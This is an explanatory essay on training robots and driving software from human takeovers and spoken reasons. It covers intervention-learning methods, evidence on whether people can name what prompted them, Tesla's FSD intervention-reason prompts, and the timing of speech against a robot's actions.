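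Other algorithms also learn from the actions the overseer allowed. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) describes how one of them, Expert Intervention Learning, sorts the states in a log. States without an intervention count as good. Because people take time to react, the bad states begin shortly before the takeover and end shortly before the person hands back control. An engineer has to choose how long these intervals are. The table assumes that she marks the last second, or ten actions, before each takeover as bad.

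| Time from first veer to takeover | Veering actions marked bad | Veering actions marked good | Sound actions marked bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 s | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| 1.0 s | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.4 s | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| 1.5 s | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 2.0 s | 10 | 10 | 0 |

A late takeover mislabels the robot's earliest mistakes as acceptable, from the moment when it had only begun to veer and a small correction would have been enough. After 100 such takeovers, the agent would have 500 examples in which starting to veer is labeled acceptable. Marking the last 1.5 seconds before each takeover as bad would remove these examples, but it would also mislabel five good actions whenever the overseer took over promptly. No single cutoff suits an overseer who talks for part of the time and whose delays vary.

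*ValueFormer* (2026) handles the uncertainty by leaving out part of the log. It describes the takeover signal as a lagging indicator and starts the bad label 1.5 seconds before the operator takes control. Training on that label skips the period from 5 to 1.5 seconds before the takeover, which is ambiguous. When the talking overseer takes over 1.5 seconds after the veer begins, the whole veer is still labeled bad. If she took 2 seconds, the first half-second would be skipped. The agent would then learn less about how veering starts, but it wouldn't learn that veering is acceptable.

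Korkmaz and Bıyık's MILE treats every action the overseer allows as evidence that she thought the robot good enough. If she takes over after ten veering actions when silent, the simplest estimate of her chance of stepping in at any one of those moments is 1 in 11, or 9.1 per cent. If she takes over after 15 when thinking aloud, the estimate falls to 1 in 16, or 6.3 per cent. With an effort of *c* = 2 in their reduced formula, the estimated gap between her own action and the robot's would shrink from 0.67 to 0.47, making veering seem about 30 per cent less bad.

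A late takeover does less harm to RLIF, another method of learning from takeovers. *UniIntervene++* (2026) explains that RLIF treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward. Reinforcement learning then passes part of this penalty back to earlier actions. If each step back keeps 95 per cent of it, the first veering action receives 60 per cent of the penalty when the takeover comes ten actions later and 46 per cent when it comes 15 actions later. The agent still learns that starting to veer was a mistake, but from a smaller penalty.

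Q-OIL, the method Teegavarapu and colleagues propose, gives a bonus reward to the overseer's corrective actions. This bonus could also raise the estimated value of earlier actions, crediting the robot for the mistakes that made the overseer step in. To prevent this, they keep two estimates of how good each action is, one with the bonus and one without, and use only the one without it to value what comes next. The actions before a takeover then gain no credit from the bonus, however late the takeover comes.

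Zhu and colleagues' method compares stretches of driving and uses the overseer's stated tolerance to decide which was worse. It ranks a stretch that provoked a takeover as worse than one that didn't, as long as the overseer was at least as tolerant during the stretch with the takeover. If speaking changes her tolerance and the log doesn't record the change, the ranking can be reversed. Suppose her tolerance is 2 when she is silent and 4 when she is talking, but the log gives 2 for both. She allows a stretch with 3 units of error while talking and interrupts one with 2.5 while silent. The method would rank the silent stretch as worse, although it contained less error.

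Whether speaking improves the labels overall depends on why the overseer stops the robot. When she stops it because she hears a bicycle bell, the robot spends the extra half-second driving normally on clear pavement, so those actions are correctly marked good. Expert Intervention Learning would wrongly mark the ten actions just before the stop as bad, but her word "bike" lets the engineer remove those labels. When she stops the robot for veering, its camera may already show the reason, so her words may add little, while her delay adds five wrong labels to the log.

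The two effects balance at a particular mix of takeovers. Let *h* be the share of takeovers with a hidden cue, and *q* the share of those in which the overseer names it. For every takeover, speech removes 10*qh* wrong labels on average and adds 5(1 − *h*). It comes out ahead when

*h* > 1 / (1 + 2*q*)

This calculation treats all wrong labels as equally harmful and assumes the full half-second delay every time. If the overseer names every hidden cue, speech improves the labels when more than a third of takeovers involve one. If she names only half of the hidden cues, more than half of takeovers must involve one for speech to improve the labels.

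## Do overseers name the cue that moved them?

Thinking aloud is worth the delays it causes only if *q*, the share of hidden cues that the overseer names, is high enough. The calculation also assumed that she never names a false cue. A silent control can't test whether either condition holds, so a researcher needs separate evidence of which cues influenced her.

### Causes that people could not name

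*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews experiments in which the researchers knew what had influenced people because they had supplied the cause themselves. In one, Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. One solution is to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When people couldn't find this solution, Maier walked past and casually set a cord swinging. They then typically solved the problem within a minute, but fewer than a third mentioned the swinging cord.

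Before swinging the cord, Maier gave some people a useless hint by twirling a weight on a cord. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped. They made an error of commission as well as the error of omission made by people who only failed to mention the swinging cord.

Nisbett and Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour using a shared theory of what usually causes it, which would account for outsiders guessing the causes as well as they did.

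An engineer can measure how much an overseer's recording adds by comparing it with an outsider's guesses. In the invented log, the overseer stopped the agent 80 times for a hidden cue and 20 times for the kerb. A stranger who reads the log and always guesses "kerb" is right 20 times. If the overseer names the right cue 60 times, her recording correctly explains 40 more stops than the stranger's guesses do. If she had stopped for the kerb every time, both would be right 100 times, and the recording would have added nothing.

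Ericsson and Simon make a strong point when they reply that voicing current thoughts asks less of people than naming causes. Maier's participants and the shoppers were asked why they had done something, but a shopper thinking aloud would not be. She might say "this one feels softer", which could faithfully record what was on her mind, but she would not mention position because she never attended to it. An analyst who took "softer" as the cause of her choice would be wrong, even though she had made no claim about causes.

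The reply therefore defends some of an overseer's stated reasons better than others. A bell probably has to catch her attention before she can treat it as a sign of a bicycle, so thinking aloud should pick up that sort of cue. Other influences may never reach her attention. If the robot hit a bin ten minutes ago, or her shift is nearly over, she may stop it for a gap she would have accepted in the morning and sincerely say it was "too close". The engineer is more likely to find these influences in the log, which contains the time of day and the earlier collision, than in anything she says.

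### Checking speech against a second record

When no experimenter has supplied the cause of a judgement, researchers can compare what people say with another record of their attention. *Methodological issues in judgment and decision‐making research* (1993) used a computer to log every item of information people opened while making judgements. In one condition, people also thought aloud as they searched. Thinking aloud took extra time, as in earlier studies, but it did not affect how much people looked up, the pattern of their search, or the accuracy of their judgements. The spoken record was less complete than the computer's.

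People who thought aloud searched as they would have in silence, so reactivity does not explain the gap. They just didn't mention everything they had looked at. The gap probably overstates the number of missing reasons, though, because people can open an item, find it irrelevant and move on, and an analyst loses little if they don't mention it.

The 1993 study recommends a computer log for finding out what information people acquire, and speech for finding out how they use it or what they retrieve from memory. A robot's own log already covers much of what an overseer could see, so in supervision speech matters for the second purpose. The study also found that working with the computer tended to limit the evaluations people voiced, although practice beforehand might remove the effect. A new overseer who is still learning a control screen may likewise say less about how well she thinks the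 robot is doing.

When people only watch, researchers can record their eye movements as well as what they say. Berbaum and colleagues (2000) studied why finding one abnormality in a chest X-ray makes people more likely to miss another. An earlier eye-tracking study had suggested that people recognised the second abnormality but wrongly dismissed it. When Berbaum and colleagues had people speak as they searched, the reports suggested instead that people had failed to recognise it.

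Neither record settles the matter, because people can look at a shadow for a long time without realising what it is, and can realise what it is without saying so. The speakers also stopped showing the effect the researchers wanted to explain, so they may have searched differently from the people in the earlier eye-tracking study. Their instructions went well beyond thinking aloud, since they had to point to where they were looking and name the features they were looking for.

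A more basic limit of both methods is that they can check an overseer's words only against cues that an instrument recorded, while an engineer wants her words for the cues that no instrument recorded. An eye tracker can support her claim that she was looking at the kerb, but it can't show whether she heard a bell. The researcher would have to assume that she names bells as reliably as kerbs, when she might name them more or less reliably. Sudden noises may go unreported, as Ericsson and Simon expect, but saying "bike" is easier than describing a slight oddness in the robot's steering. The researcher can avoid the assumption by deliberately ringing the bell, much as Maier set the cord swinging.

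### What practice leaves unsaid

Even a truthful overseer who is willing to talk may have little to say, because skill can outrun the ability to describe it. Berry and Broadbent (1984) showed this with simulated systems, including the sugar factory, where people tried to hold production at a target. In the usual version of the task, the output in each round is

*P* = 2*W* − *P*₋₁ + *e*

where *W* is the workforce in hundreds, *P*₋₁ is the previous round's output in thousands of tons, and *e* is a random disturbance of −1, 0 or +1. The previous output makes the factory confusing. After an output of 9, a workforce of 900 gives about 9 again, but after an output of 6 the same workforce gives about 12. To reach a target of 9, a player should choose the number halfway between the target and the last output, so that after an output of 7 the right workforce is 800.

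Practice made people better at controlling such systems but no better at answering written questions about how the systems worked. Explaining the systems to people improved their answers but not their control. Thinking aloud had no effect on its own, but combining it with an explanation improved control.

The written questions came after the task, so the experiments don't show that people had nothing in mind while they played. A player may remember that 800 workers did well the last time output was 7, and act on it, without working out the rule. If she were thinking aloud, she could say "seven, so eight", which would be true and useful. But she could not state the general rule, which a questionnaire is likely to ask for. An overseer who has seen hundreds of near misses may be in a similar position. She knows when to step in, and she might say "now" or "here we go again", but she may never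 have thought separately about the features that distinguish this moment from a harmless one.

Experts and trainees can report different things about the same image. Jaarsma, Jarodzka and colleagues (2014) showed people microscope images of colon tissue for two seconds each, then asked what they had seen. Trainee pathologists concentrated on naming diseases, while qualified ones talked about how typical the tissue looked. By analogy, a trainee overseer might say "bike" where a veteran says "that's not right". The veteran's remark is useful because it shows the engineer that the veteran stopped the robot on purpose, but it doesn't identify the cue.

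The engineer could ask the overseer for more immediately after the stop. Ericsson argued in 2006 that people can recall their thoughts quite accurately after a task that takes five to ten seconds. Russo and colleagues found forgetting and fabrication in reports made straight after a problem, but this does not contradict him, because their problems took 14 to 36 seconds on average when solved silently. A stop for a bicycle bell takes about two seconds. But the recovery may last much longer, and the overseer is steering the robot throughout. By the time she hands back control, half a minute may have passed since the bell rang.

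### Reasons that were already in the log

Two studies from 2026 examine why people step in when they supervise robots, one through their stated reasons and the other through their behaviour. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 staff and students supervised a simulated tracked robot as it explored four tunnels. Everyone watched the same recording of each run until they stepped in. They could do this only once per tunnel, by marking a point on the map for the robot to drive to. After each tunnel they rated their timing as early, late or about right, and gave their reasons.

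The 11 novices mostly cited obvious signs, such as the robot stopping or, as one put it, being "stuck near a wall". The five experienced operators said they had given the robot time to sort itself out and stepped in when it was being inefficient. Novices did step in earlier than the other groups, which is modest evidence that the reasons were honest. However, the statistical test treats each person's four runs as if they came from four different people, so the difference between the groups is less certain than the published figures suggest.

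Because everyone saw the same recordings, a researcher could check many of the reasons against the robot's movements. One participant with intermediate experience said they intervened in the third tunnel because the robot had been stuck against a wall, and that they had waited 10 to 20 seconds. According to Jiang and colleagues, the robot did not get stuck in that tunnel until late, when it chose a long passage it had already explored over a short new one. Perhaps the participant mistook a brief pause for a jam, or was thinking of another tunnel. Jiang and colleagues do not pursue the discrepancy, though systematically comparing the reasons with the recordings would have directly tested the reports' veridicality.

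Participants' confidence would have been a poor guide to how useful their interventions were. Among the 19 who rated their confidence, novices averaged 7.0 out of 10, experienced operators 6.8 and intermediates 4.2. Yet the novices' interventions did not reliably help the robot cover more ground than it would have covered alone, and the intermediates' interventions were more useful. An engineer who gave more weight to confident explanations would therefore favour the novices over the intermediates.

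Teegavarapu and colleagues reached a similar picture of takeovers without reporting any stated reasons. Their model turns the stalling they observed into a test on *V*, a score for how well placed the robot is to finish, and makes a takeover more likely when

*V*(now) − *V*(*k* steps ago) < δ

where δ is the least progress that counts. If δ were 0.05, for example, a robot whose score had crept from 0.60 to 0.61 would count as stalled. They fitted *k* and δ to the behaviour of their eight participants. When they used the model as a simulated overseer to compare six learning algorithms, it ranked them in the same order as real people's supervision did.

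People say they step in because the robot is stuck, and other people, who weren't asked for their reasons, step in when it has stopped making progress. This agreement makes "it was stuck" a believable reason, but it also shows why the reason is of little use to the learner. A stall is visible in the trajectory, where Teegavarapu and colleagues found it by calculation. A stranger reading the log would have guessed the same reason, so hearing it from the overseer adds almost nothing and reveals no hidden cue.

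The tunnel study could hardly have produced a hidden cue like the bicycle bell, because its operators sat at a screen and saw the map, camera pictures and status messages that the robot sent. On a pavement, the overseer can see and hear more than the robot can, so the proportion of takeovers with a hidden cue may be much larger, but we can't tell from either study how large.

Some of the operators' remarks did contain information missing from the log. A log can show that the robot sat by a wall for 15 seconds before anyone stepped in, but not whether the operator was being patient or had failed to notice. The participant who described waiting 10 to 20 seconds, because the robot "sometimes figures out an issue", answered that question. This is the same kind of information as the tolerance numbers Zhu and colleagues collected, and it would stop a learner from treating the 15 seconds as approved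 behaviour.

### Tesla's question to its drivers

Tesla has asked drivers for reasons on a far larger scale. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software, or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road and takes over when necessary. In May 2026, Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on ‘Full Self-Driving’* (2026) reported nearly half a million active subscribers.

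The company began in 2023 with voluntary voice notes. Cihak's *FSD Beta v11* describes the first version, in which a card reading "What happened?" appeared on the screen after a takeover, and the driver could press a button on the steering wheel and talk for up to ten seconds. For most drivers, this replaced a button that flagged a moment as unsatisfactory without recording why. The notes were reports after the fact, not think-aloud, but drivers gave them within seconds of the takeover and in their own words. According to Electrek, the card disappeared after a few seconds if the driver ignored it. Drivers with nothing to say could therefore stay silent, which leaves gaps in the record but gives people little reason to make things up.

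In late April 2026, Tesla made it compulsory for drivers to say why they had taken over from its FSD software. Its in-car release notes, as copied in EV Inventory's *Tesla 2026.2 Release Notes* (2026), do not mention giving a reason for FSD version 14.3.1. For version 14.3.2, they invite drivers to "help Tesla improve Self-Driving by selecting an intervention reason" after taking over, but do not mention that the request would stay on the screen until the driver answered. Electrek reports that Tesla added the invitation only after releasing the update, and that drivers had to choose one of four options or record a voice note. The options were initially Preference, Comfort, Critical and Other.

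Drivers soon complained that the request appeared just when they needed to concentrate on the road, and that the options often didn't match their reasons for intervening. Several told Electrek that they tapped one at random to clear the screen. Others pressed the microphone button twice, which sent an empty voice note. Tesla quickly made the menu smaller and let drivers use the car's other controls while it was open. Tesla North's *Tesla Refines FSD Intervention Screen with Slicker, Less Obtrusive Design* (2026) quotes a tester who liked being able to answer "later when I'm ready". Answering later was safer, but drivers could now answer long after the five to ten seconds within which Ericsson thinks memory for a short task is reliable.

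Infobae (2026) reports that in June Tesla began requiring voice notes to last at least three seconds, so that tapping an option became the faster way to get past the question. The change probably made the data worse, because it gave drivers who didn't want to answer a reason to tap at random. Engineers can recognise an empty voice note and discard it, but they can't tell from the data whether a tap was random or sincere.

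The compulsory question may also have made drivers take over less often. In Korkmaz and Bıyık's model, it would add to *c*, the effort of taking over. For a mistake that gave a 9 per cent chance of a takeover when *c* was 2, raising *c* to 2.2 would lower the chance to about 6 per cent, so a learner would receive objections to fewer of the car's small mistakes. Electrek and other outlets describe annoyed drivers, but they don't report whether those drivers took over less often.

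By June the options were Navigation, Parking, Critical and Other, and even sincere answers could reveal little about hidden cues. Tesla can already tell from the trajectory that a driver took over while the car was parking. "Critical" describes the seriousness of the situation but not its cause, so a driver who heard an ambulance behind her and a driver who saw a child in the road might both choose it. "Navigation" comes closest to revealing a hidden cue, because a driver may know about a closed road or want to take a different route, but Tesla can't tell which from the label. A driver could say "ambulance behind me" in a voice note, but reluctant drivers had been sending empty ones.

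The options were better suited to counting. Infobae reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said parking problems were the most common reason for takeovers and that FSD would learn where users like to park. A ranking like this can stay the same even when many answers are careless, if those answers are spread across the options. The table below uses invented true shares and assumes that 40 per cent of answers are arbitrary.

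| Option | True share | Reported, arbitrary answers spread evenly | Reported, arbitrary answers all "Critical" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Navigation | 25% | 25% | 15% |
| Other | 15% | 19% | 9% |
| Critical | 10% | 16% | 46% |

Careless answers leave parking in first place if they are spread evenly across the options, but if they all go to one option, that option can overtake it. Teslarati's *Tesla removed the most annoying part of Full Self-Driving* (2026) reports something closer to the second pattern, with many owners so irritated that they chose "Critical" every time. The outlet gives no count, and Musk's remark suggests either that such drivers were too few to change the ranking or that Tesla had other evidence about parking.

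The same article reports that the menu disappeared in November with FSD version 15. Tesla may have removed it in response to the complaints, or because it no longer needed the answers. At the same time, Tesla claimed to have improved the "critical intervention rate" 25-fold. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) points out that the company has not defined a critical intervention or said what it is comparing the new rate with. If the old rate included drivers' taps on "Critical", irritated owners would have inflated it, and removing the menu would have lowered the new rate whether or not the car drove better. Tesla may well count critical interventions in some other way.

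Teslarati expects Tesla's AI to infer the causes of takeovers without asking drivers. That might work when a driver takes over because the car is parking clumsily, but not when the driver is reacting to a siren that only they heard.

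## Can spoken reasons be matched in time to the agent's actions?

If a driver hears a siren, takes over, and records a voice note in answer to a question about that takeover, she doesn't have to say when she heard the siren, because the note is already linked to the takeover. Concurrent think-aloud doesn't link speech to actions in this way. A shift produces hours of audio, and someone has to work out which of the robot's actions a word like "bike" goes with.

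Matching spoken reasons to actions takes three steps, each with its own error. First, the engineer puts the audio and the trajectory on one clock. Software then finds when the overseer said each word. Finally, the engineer subtracts the overseer's speech lag to estimate when she noticed the cue. Good equipment and software nearly eliminate the error in the first two steps. The third step depends on the overseer and contributes most of the error.

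### One clock for the voice and the robot

A voice recorder and a robot usually keep separate clocks, which may disagree at the start and drift apart afterwards. Suppose one clock gains 50 millionths of a second on the other every second, a plausible figure for cheap electronics. If an engineer aligned the recordings only at the start of an eight-hour shift, the speech would be out of step with the robot's actions by 0.18 seconds after an hour and by 1.44 seconds at the end of the shift.

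Storing the audio can also delay it. *Where Words Begin and End* (Zolkepli, 2026) measured the delay that several programs for compressing telephone calls added to clean speech. For most, the delay was negligible, but low-rate MP3, a common format for archived calls, delayed all 1,344 recordings by 138 milliseconds. That is longer than one action for a robot that acts ten times a second. Because the delay was constant, an engineer who knows about it can subtract it.

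A better solution is to give every instrument the same time signal. For *NARRATE*, Yousefi Zadeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) recorded experienced drivers explaining their decisions on public roads in Brisbane. Their car synchronised its cameras, laser scanner and motion sensors to a once-per-second pulse from a GPS receiver. They still had to discard one driver's whole session because they could not recover the times of its events. An engineer in the back seat tagged 2,138 moments during the drives, and the researchers dropped 85 of them (4 per cent), for reasons that included mistimed tags and explanations that they could not find in the transcript. That loss is small, but few employers would put an engineer beside every overseer.

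Matching a control-room overseer's remarks to the robot's actions also requires correcting for video delay. If the video reaches her 0.3 seconds late, a pedestrian she notices at 12.1 seconds was in front of the robot at 11.8 seconds. The log has to record the delay so that this correction can be made later.

### When she said the word

A speech recogniser can report a time for each word as it transcribes, or a second program, called a forced aligner, can use the finished transcript to find where each word starts and ends in the audio. *FA-Bench* (Chu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on recordings in which people had marked the word boundaries by hand. Some of the results for clean recordings appear below. The timing errors cover only words that the recogniser got right.

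| System | Average timing error, read speech | Average timing error, conversation | Word error rate, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parakeet | 79 ms | 81 ms | 11.0% |
| IBM | 72 ms | 62 ms | 12.4% |
| Azure | 64 ms | 85 ms | 11.5% |
| Amazon | 56 ms | 53 ms | 10.3% |
| Google Chirp 2 | 33 ms | 27 ms | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-ASR, then the Montreal Forced Aligner | 22 ms | 23 ms | 10.4% |

Whisper, OpenAI's widely used open recogniser, did worst among the main systems on read speech, with an average timing error of 148 milliseconds. Nearly all of that error was bias, with words placed about 150 milliseconds too early. Whisper got the length of words right to within 16 milliseconds, so an engineer who checked only word durations would not notice the shift. Seven of the eight commercial recognisers started words late, three of them by more than 50 milliseconds. An engineer can measure a steady bias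 on a few minutes of hand-marked speech and remove it.

Running a separate aligner over the transcript is a more thorough fix. Olign, an aligner sold by the company of some of the researchers, did best in the benchmark, but the free Montreal Forced Aligner came within a few milliseconds of it on read speech. *Montreal Forced Aligner and the state of speech-to-text alignment in 2026* (2026) reports average errors below 15 milliseconds for that program, against the 22 in the table. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, since Chu and colleagues point out that its developers' evaluation left out the first and last boundary of every utterance, which are the only boundaries when an overseer says just "bike".

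According to Zolkepli, many neural aligners start words late because they learn the order of the sounds but not their position. They mark each letter with a brief spike somewhere inside the sound and treat everything between the spikes as blank. In his test, the first spike came a median of 33 milliseconds after the true start of the word. The delay was about 54 milliseconds for words such as "bike" and "bell", where hand-marked boundaries include the short silence while the lips are closed. He then trained a new aligner on boundaries that people had placed. Its average error was 11.6 milliseconds on read speech and 16.0 on real landline calls, where the Montreal program's was 36.5. He tested his own aligner, but there is little room for improvement in any case, since four people who marked the same conversations by hand placed boundaries that differed by 26 milliseconds on average.

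The precision an engineer needs depends on the purpose. According to *FuseAlign* (2026), errors of tens of milliseconds can spoil an edit to an audio recording, while subtitles tolerate errors of a few hundred milliseconds at word boundaries. Matching an overseer's words to the actions of a robot that acts every 100 milliseconds requires precision between these two, and a good aligner will put each word in the right step or an adjacent one.

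The last column of the table is more worrying than the first two, because about one word in ten is wrong in conversational speech and an aligner can't time a word that the recogniser missed. Think-aloud speech is also full of fragments and hesitations. *Noise-Robust Forced Alignment for Spontaneous Speech* (2026) warns that a transcript that leaves out a hesitation or a laugh mislabels that stretch of audio for any aligner trained on it. A transcript without the "er" before "bike" is therefore a poor basis for timing "bike".

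### Words that nobody said

Recognisers also output words during silence, and an overseer is silent for much of her shift. In a second paper, *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) played Whisper 42 clips of faint background noise in a room. The large-v3 version produced words for 61.9 per cent of them and at least a full stop for every one. It also produced words for 97 per cent of 600 music clips and 89.9 per cent of 1,168 clips of other sounds without a voice.

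Estimates of how often Whisper invents text vary with the audio and with what counts as invented. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a study by Barański and colleagues in which the same version of Whisper produced text for 40.3 per cent of inputs without speech. It also cites Koenecke and colleagues, who found unsupported content in about 1 per cent of transcripts of people talking, more often when the recordings had long pauses. Think-aloud recordings have both speech and long gaps, so neither figure applies directly to them.

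Whisper has one part that encodes the sound and another, in effect a language model, that writes text to fit. When the sound contains little evidence of speech, the language model still produces likely sentences, such as "thank you for watching". An engineer would spot that phrase in an overseer's transcript but might miss an invented "watch out", which the software would timestamp like any other remark. If the timestamp fell near a stop, the log would contain a reason that the overseer never gave.

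If the microphone picks up a bicycle bell, a horn or a slammed door while the overseer is silent, the speech recogniser may add words that nobody said. These words could cluster at the moments when the engineer is looking for a reason.

Engineers usually put a voice detector in front of the recogniser so that it transcribes only speech. Another option, examined in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), is to skip long silences. This suits a quiet control room better than a pavement, where traffic fills the gaps between remarks. A third approach is to retrain the recogniser to output nothing when nobody is speaking, but this can also make it miss real speech. Zolkepli reports that one retrained version produced words on only 16.7 per cent of the room clips, but recovered 41.1 per cent of spoken phrases, against 69.8 per cent for the original. That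 makes it a poor choice for an overseer's log, because the missing phrases are likely to include short remarks like "bike".

Zolkepli's own retraining used recordings in which the same phrases were absent and recordings in which they were actually spoken. It reduced invented words on the room clips to 2.4 per cent and raised the share of real phrases recovered to 82.7 per cent. On real recordings without a voice, the retrained model still produced words 47.8 per cent of the time, so the voice detector is still necessary.

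### From the word to the cue

After finding when the overseer said "cyclist", the engineer still needs to know the speech lag. Part of the lag is the time it takes to recognise something and find its name. In the laboratory, people generally begin to name a picture of a familiar object in a little under a second, and people describing a scene tend to start looking at each object about that long before they name it. An overseer also has to stop the robot, and if attention has a bottleneck, choosing to press stop delays choosing the word.

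Evidence suggests that when people talk and use their hands together, the action usually comes first. In *Cognitive Principles in Robust Multimodal Interpretation* (2011), people instructing a computer through gestures and speech gestured before saying the matching words 85 per cent of the time. Pointing at a screen is less urgent than stopping a robot, but the order is the same as in the cyclist example, where the overseer presses stop and then says "bike".

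The larger difficulty is that the lag varies, especially if the overseer is already talking. Suppose her lag averages 1.4 seconds when she starts from silence, with a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds, and that one bell in five rings while she is mid-sentence, adding 2 seconds because she finishes the sentence first. Her average lag rises only to 1.8 seconds, but the standard deviation nearly triples, to 0.85. A program can recover most of the lost precision by using one lag for remarks that begin from silence and another for the rest, since the transcript shows whether she was mid-sentence when she pressed stop.

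The study of gestures matched gestures to words by their order instead of by clock time, and this worked slightly better. For example, an overseer might stop a robot at 10 seconds and again at 12, then say "bike" at 12.5 and "kerb" at 14. A program that looks for the nearest stop assigns both remarks to the second one, while matching by order correctly pairs "bike" with the first stop and "kerb" with the second. But if she never explains the first stop, matching by order pairs it with the remark about the second, and every later remark may also be matched to the wrong stop. Order helps most when two stops come close together, and the program should still not pair a stop with a remark that came half a minute later.

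### Spreading the credit for a button press

A simpler version of this problem arises when people train agents with buttons. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, a method in which a person watches an agent and presses one key to approve of what it does and another to disapprove. The agent learns to predict the person's approval and chooses the action with the highest predicted approval. When an agent acts several times a second, by the time the person presses a key in response to one action, the agent may have taken several more.

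Knox and Stone spread the credit for each press over a window of past steps. They start with a curve *f* that describes how long people take to respond. The credit for a step that began *t₁* seconds before the press and ended *t₀* seconds before it is the area under the curve between those times:

credit = ∫ *f*(*x*) d*x*, from *t₀* to *t₁*

The credits add up to 1, so each one is the probability that the person was reacting to that step. Steps in the last 0.2 seconds before the person responds get no credit, on the assumption that nobody reacts faster than that.

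In one test, a simulated car had to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and it acted about every 150 milliseconds. The method treated every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds from the car's action to the overseer's press as equally likely. If a press arrives just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, the step before it gets about 25%, and the two steps before that get about 37.5% each.

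| Step began before the press | Step ended before the press | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 s | 0 s | 0% |
| 0.30 s | 0.15 s | 25% |
| 0.45 s | 0.30 s | 37.5% |
| 0.60 s | 0.45 s | 37.5% |

The agent then predicts the person's approval of this weighted mixture of steps, compares the prediction with the key the person pressed, and corrects its estimate for each step in proportion to that step's credit. Nineteen people trained the car this way. On average, their agents did better over the first few attempts than agents that learned from the task's own score, although a version of the score-learning agent tuned for longer training caught up.

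The method assumes that each press concerns a single past step. Knox and Stone expected this to be wrong sometimes but thought it would do little harm, because the credit was spread over neighbouring steps anyway. Researchers still disagree about the shape of the window over which to spread it. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes the best shape as unclear and largely unexplored, and notes that many projects use a flat window based on average reaction time.

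Knox and Stone suggested that a trainer could say "yes" or "no" instead of pressing a key, and later work has applied their time window to speech. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024), which studies tone of voice as feedback, uses one of their example curves. This is reasonable when speech replaces a button press, since "no!" is quick to say and refers to what has just happened. It fits reasons poorly, because they take longer to put into words and often concern some other time.

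### Remarks about the past, the present and the future

The clearest evidence on the order of spoken thoughts and actions comes from a field study, *From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary* (Omeiza, Anjomshoae and colleagues, 2022). An advanced driving instructor thought aloud while driving around London in a car fitted with a microphone, cameras and a laser scanner. The researchers selected three hour-long recordings, which included 87 stops and 60 lane changes, and watched each of these moments repeatedly along with what he said.

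The driver usually spoke in the same order. He first said what he saw, naming the kind of road user, what it was doing and where it was. A typical observation was "Got a bus pulling up on the left hand side". Then he said what he planned to do, sometimes with the traffic rule behind it. Once he had carried out the plan and the car was moving steadily, he made general remarks about things like the road layout or people on the pavement. In some cases, though, he stated the plan while he was carrying it out or afterwards.

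The instructor's cue words therefore usually came before his actions, while "bike" comes after the stop in the cyclist example. The difference probably depends on how much warning the person has. The instructor most often stopped for traffic lights, pedestrians crossing and queues, which a driver can see coming. He also knew his own plans because he was driving, whereas an overseer has to guess the robot's plans and may have no warning of the cyclist at all. The study followed a single driver who already had experience thinking aloud while driving, which may also partly explain why his words usually came first.

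In *Multimodal Robot Programming by Demonstration* (2023), people spoke aloud while they guided a robot through a task by hand. Some repeated a word for as long as a movement should last, as in "close close close close" while the gripper shut. They also talked about the order of the task, its goals and errors to avoid. The repeated words cover a whole stretch of the trajectory, while a remark about a goal may not belong to any particular step.

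The table shows the result of applying TAMER's window, from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds before the signal, to invented remarks from an overseer.

| Remark | When she says it | What it concerns | What the window would credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bike" | 0.6 s after pressing stop | a bell before the stop | the stop itself |
| "That van's about to pull out" | 3 s before pressing stop | something that has not happened yet | ordinary driving |
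| "Still fine, still fine" | throughout a narrow passage | the whole passage | a few steps of it |
| "Left would have hit the bin" | 5 s after the turn | an action the robot did not take | whatever it was doing by then |

A program therefore has to interpret a remark before it can place it in time. The tense helps somewhat, and a language model could probably tell warnings from explanations. For a warning, the program should search forward in time to the next takeover or to the moment the danger passed.

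### An illustrative calculation

This example uses invented figures to show how the errors combine. A delivery robot acts ten times a second. The overseer takes over at 12.9 seconds, and the speech recogniser timestamps the word "cyclist" at 13.5 seconds. Earlier tests with this overseer suggest a speech lag of 1.4 seconds with a spread of 0.3 seconds, and the word timing has an error of 0.2 seconds. The two recordings share a clock, so aligning them adds no error.

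The best estimate of when she noticed the cue is

13.5 − 1.4 = 12.1 seconds

If the two errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.36 seconds

So the cue falls at 12.1 seconds, give or take 0.36 seconds, or about four steps. If the errors follow a normal distribution, there is about a two-in-three chance that the cue came within that range. TAMER's window would have covered 12.9 to 13.3 seconds, when the overseer was already in control.

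A better aligner would help little. Cutting its timing error from 0.2 seconds to 0.02 would reduce the uncertainty in the estimate only from 0.36 seconds to 0.30, because almost all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the lag. Halving the spread of the lag to 0.15 seconds would reduce the uncertainty to 0.25, even with the less accurate aligner.

The square root applies only to errors that scatter in both directions. Steady biases shift every estimate by their full amount, although biases in opposite directions can partly cancel. Whisper's times are about 150 milliseconds early and the MP3 delay is 138 milliseconds, so an engineer who overlooked both would be out by only about 12 milliseconds. If she then switched to a more accurate recogniser, her error would grow by more than a tenth of a second, and she might blame the new recogniser.

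Whether an error of four steps matters depends on what the engineer does with the word.

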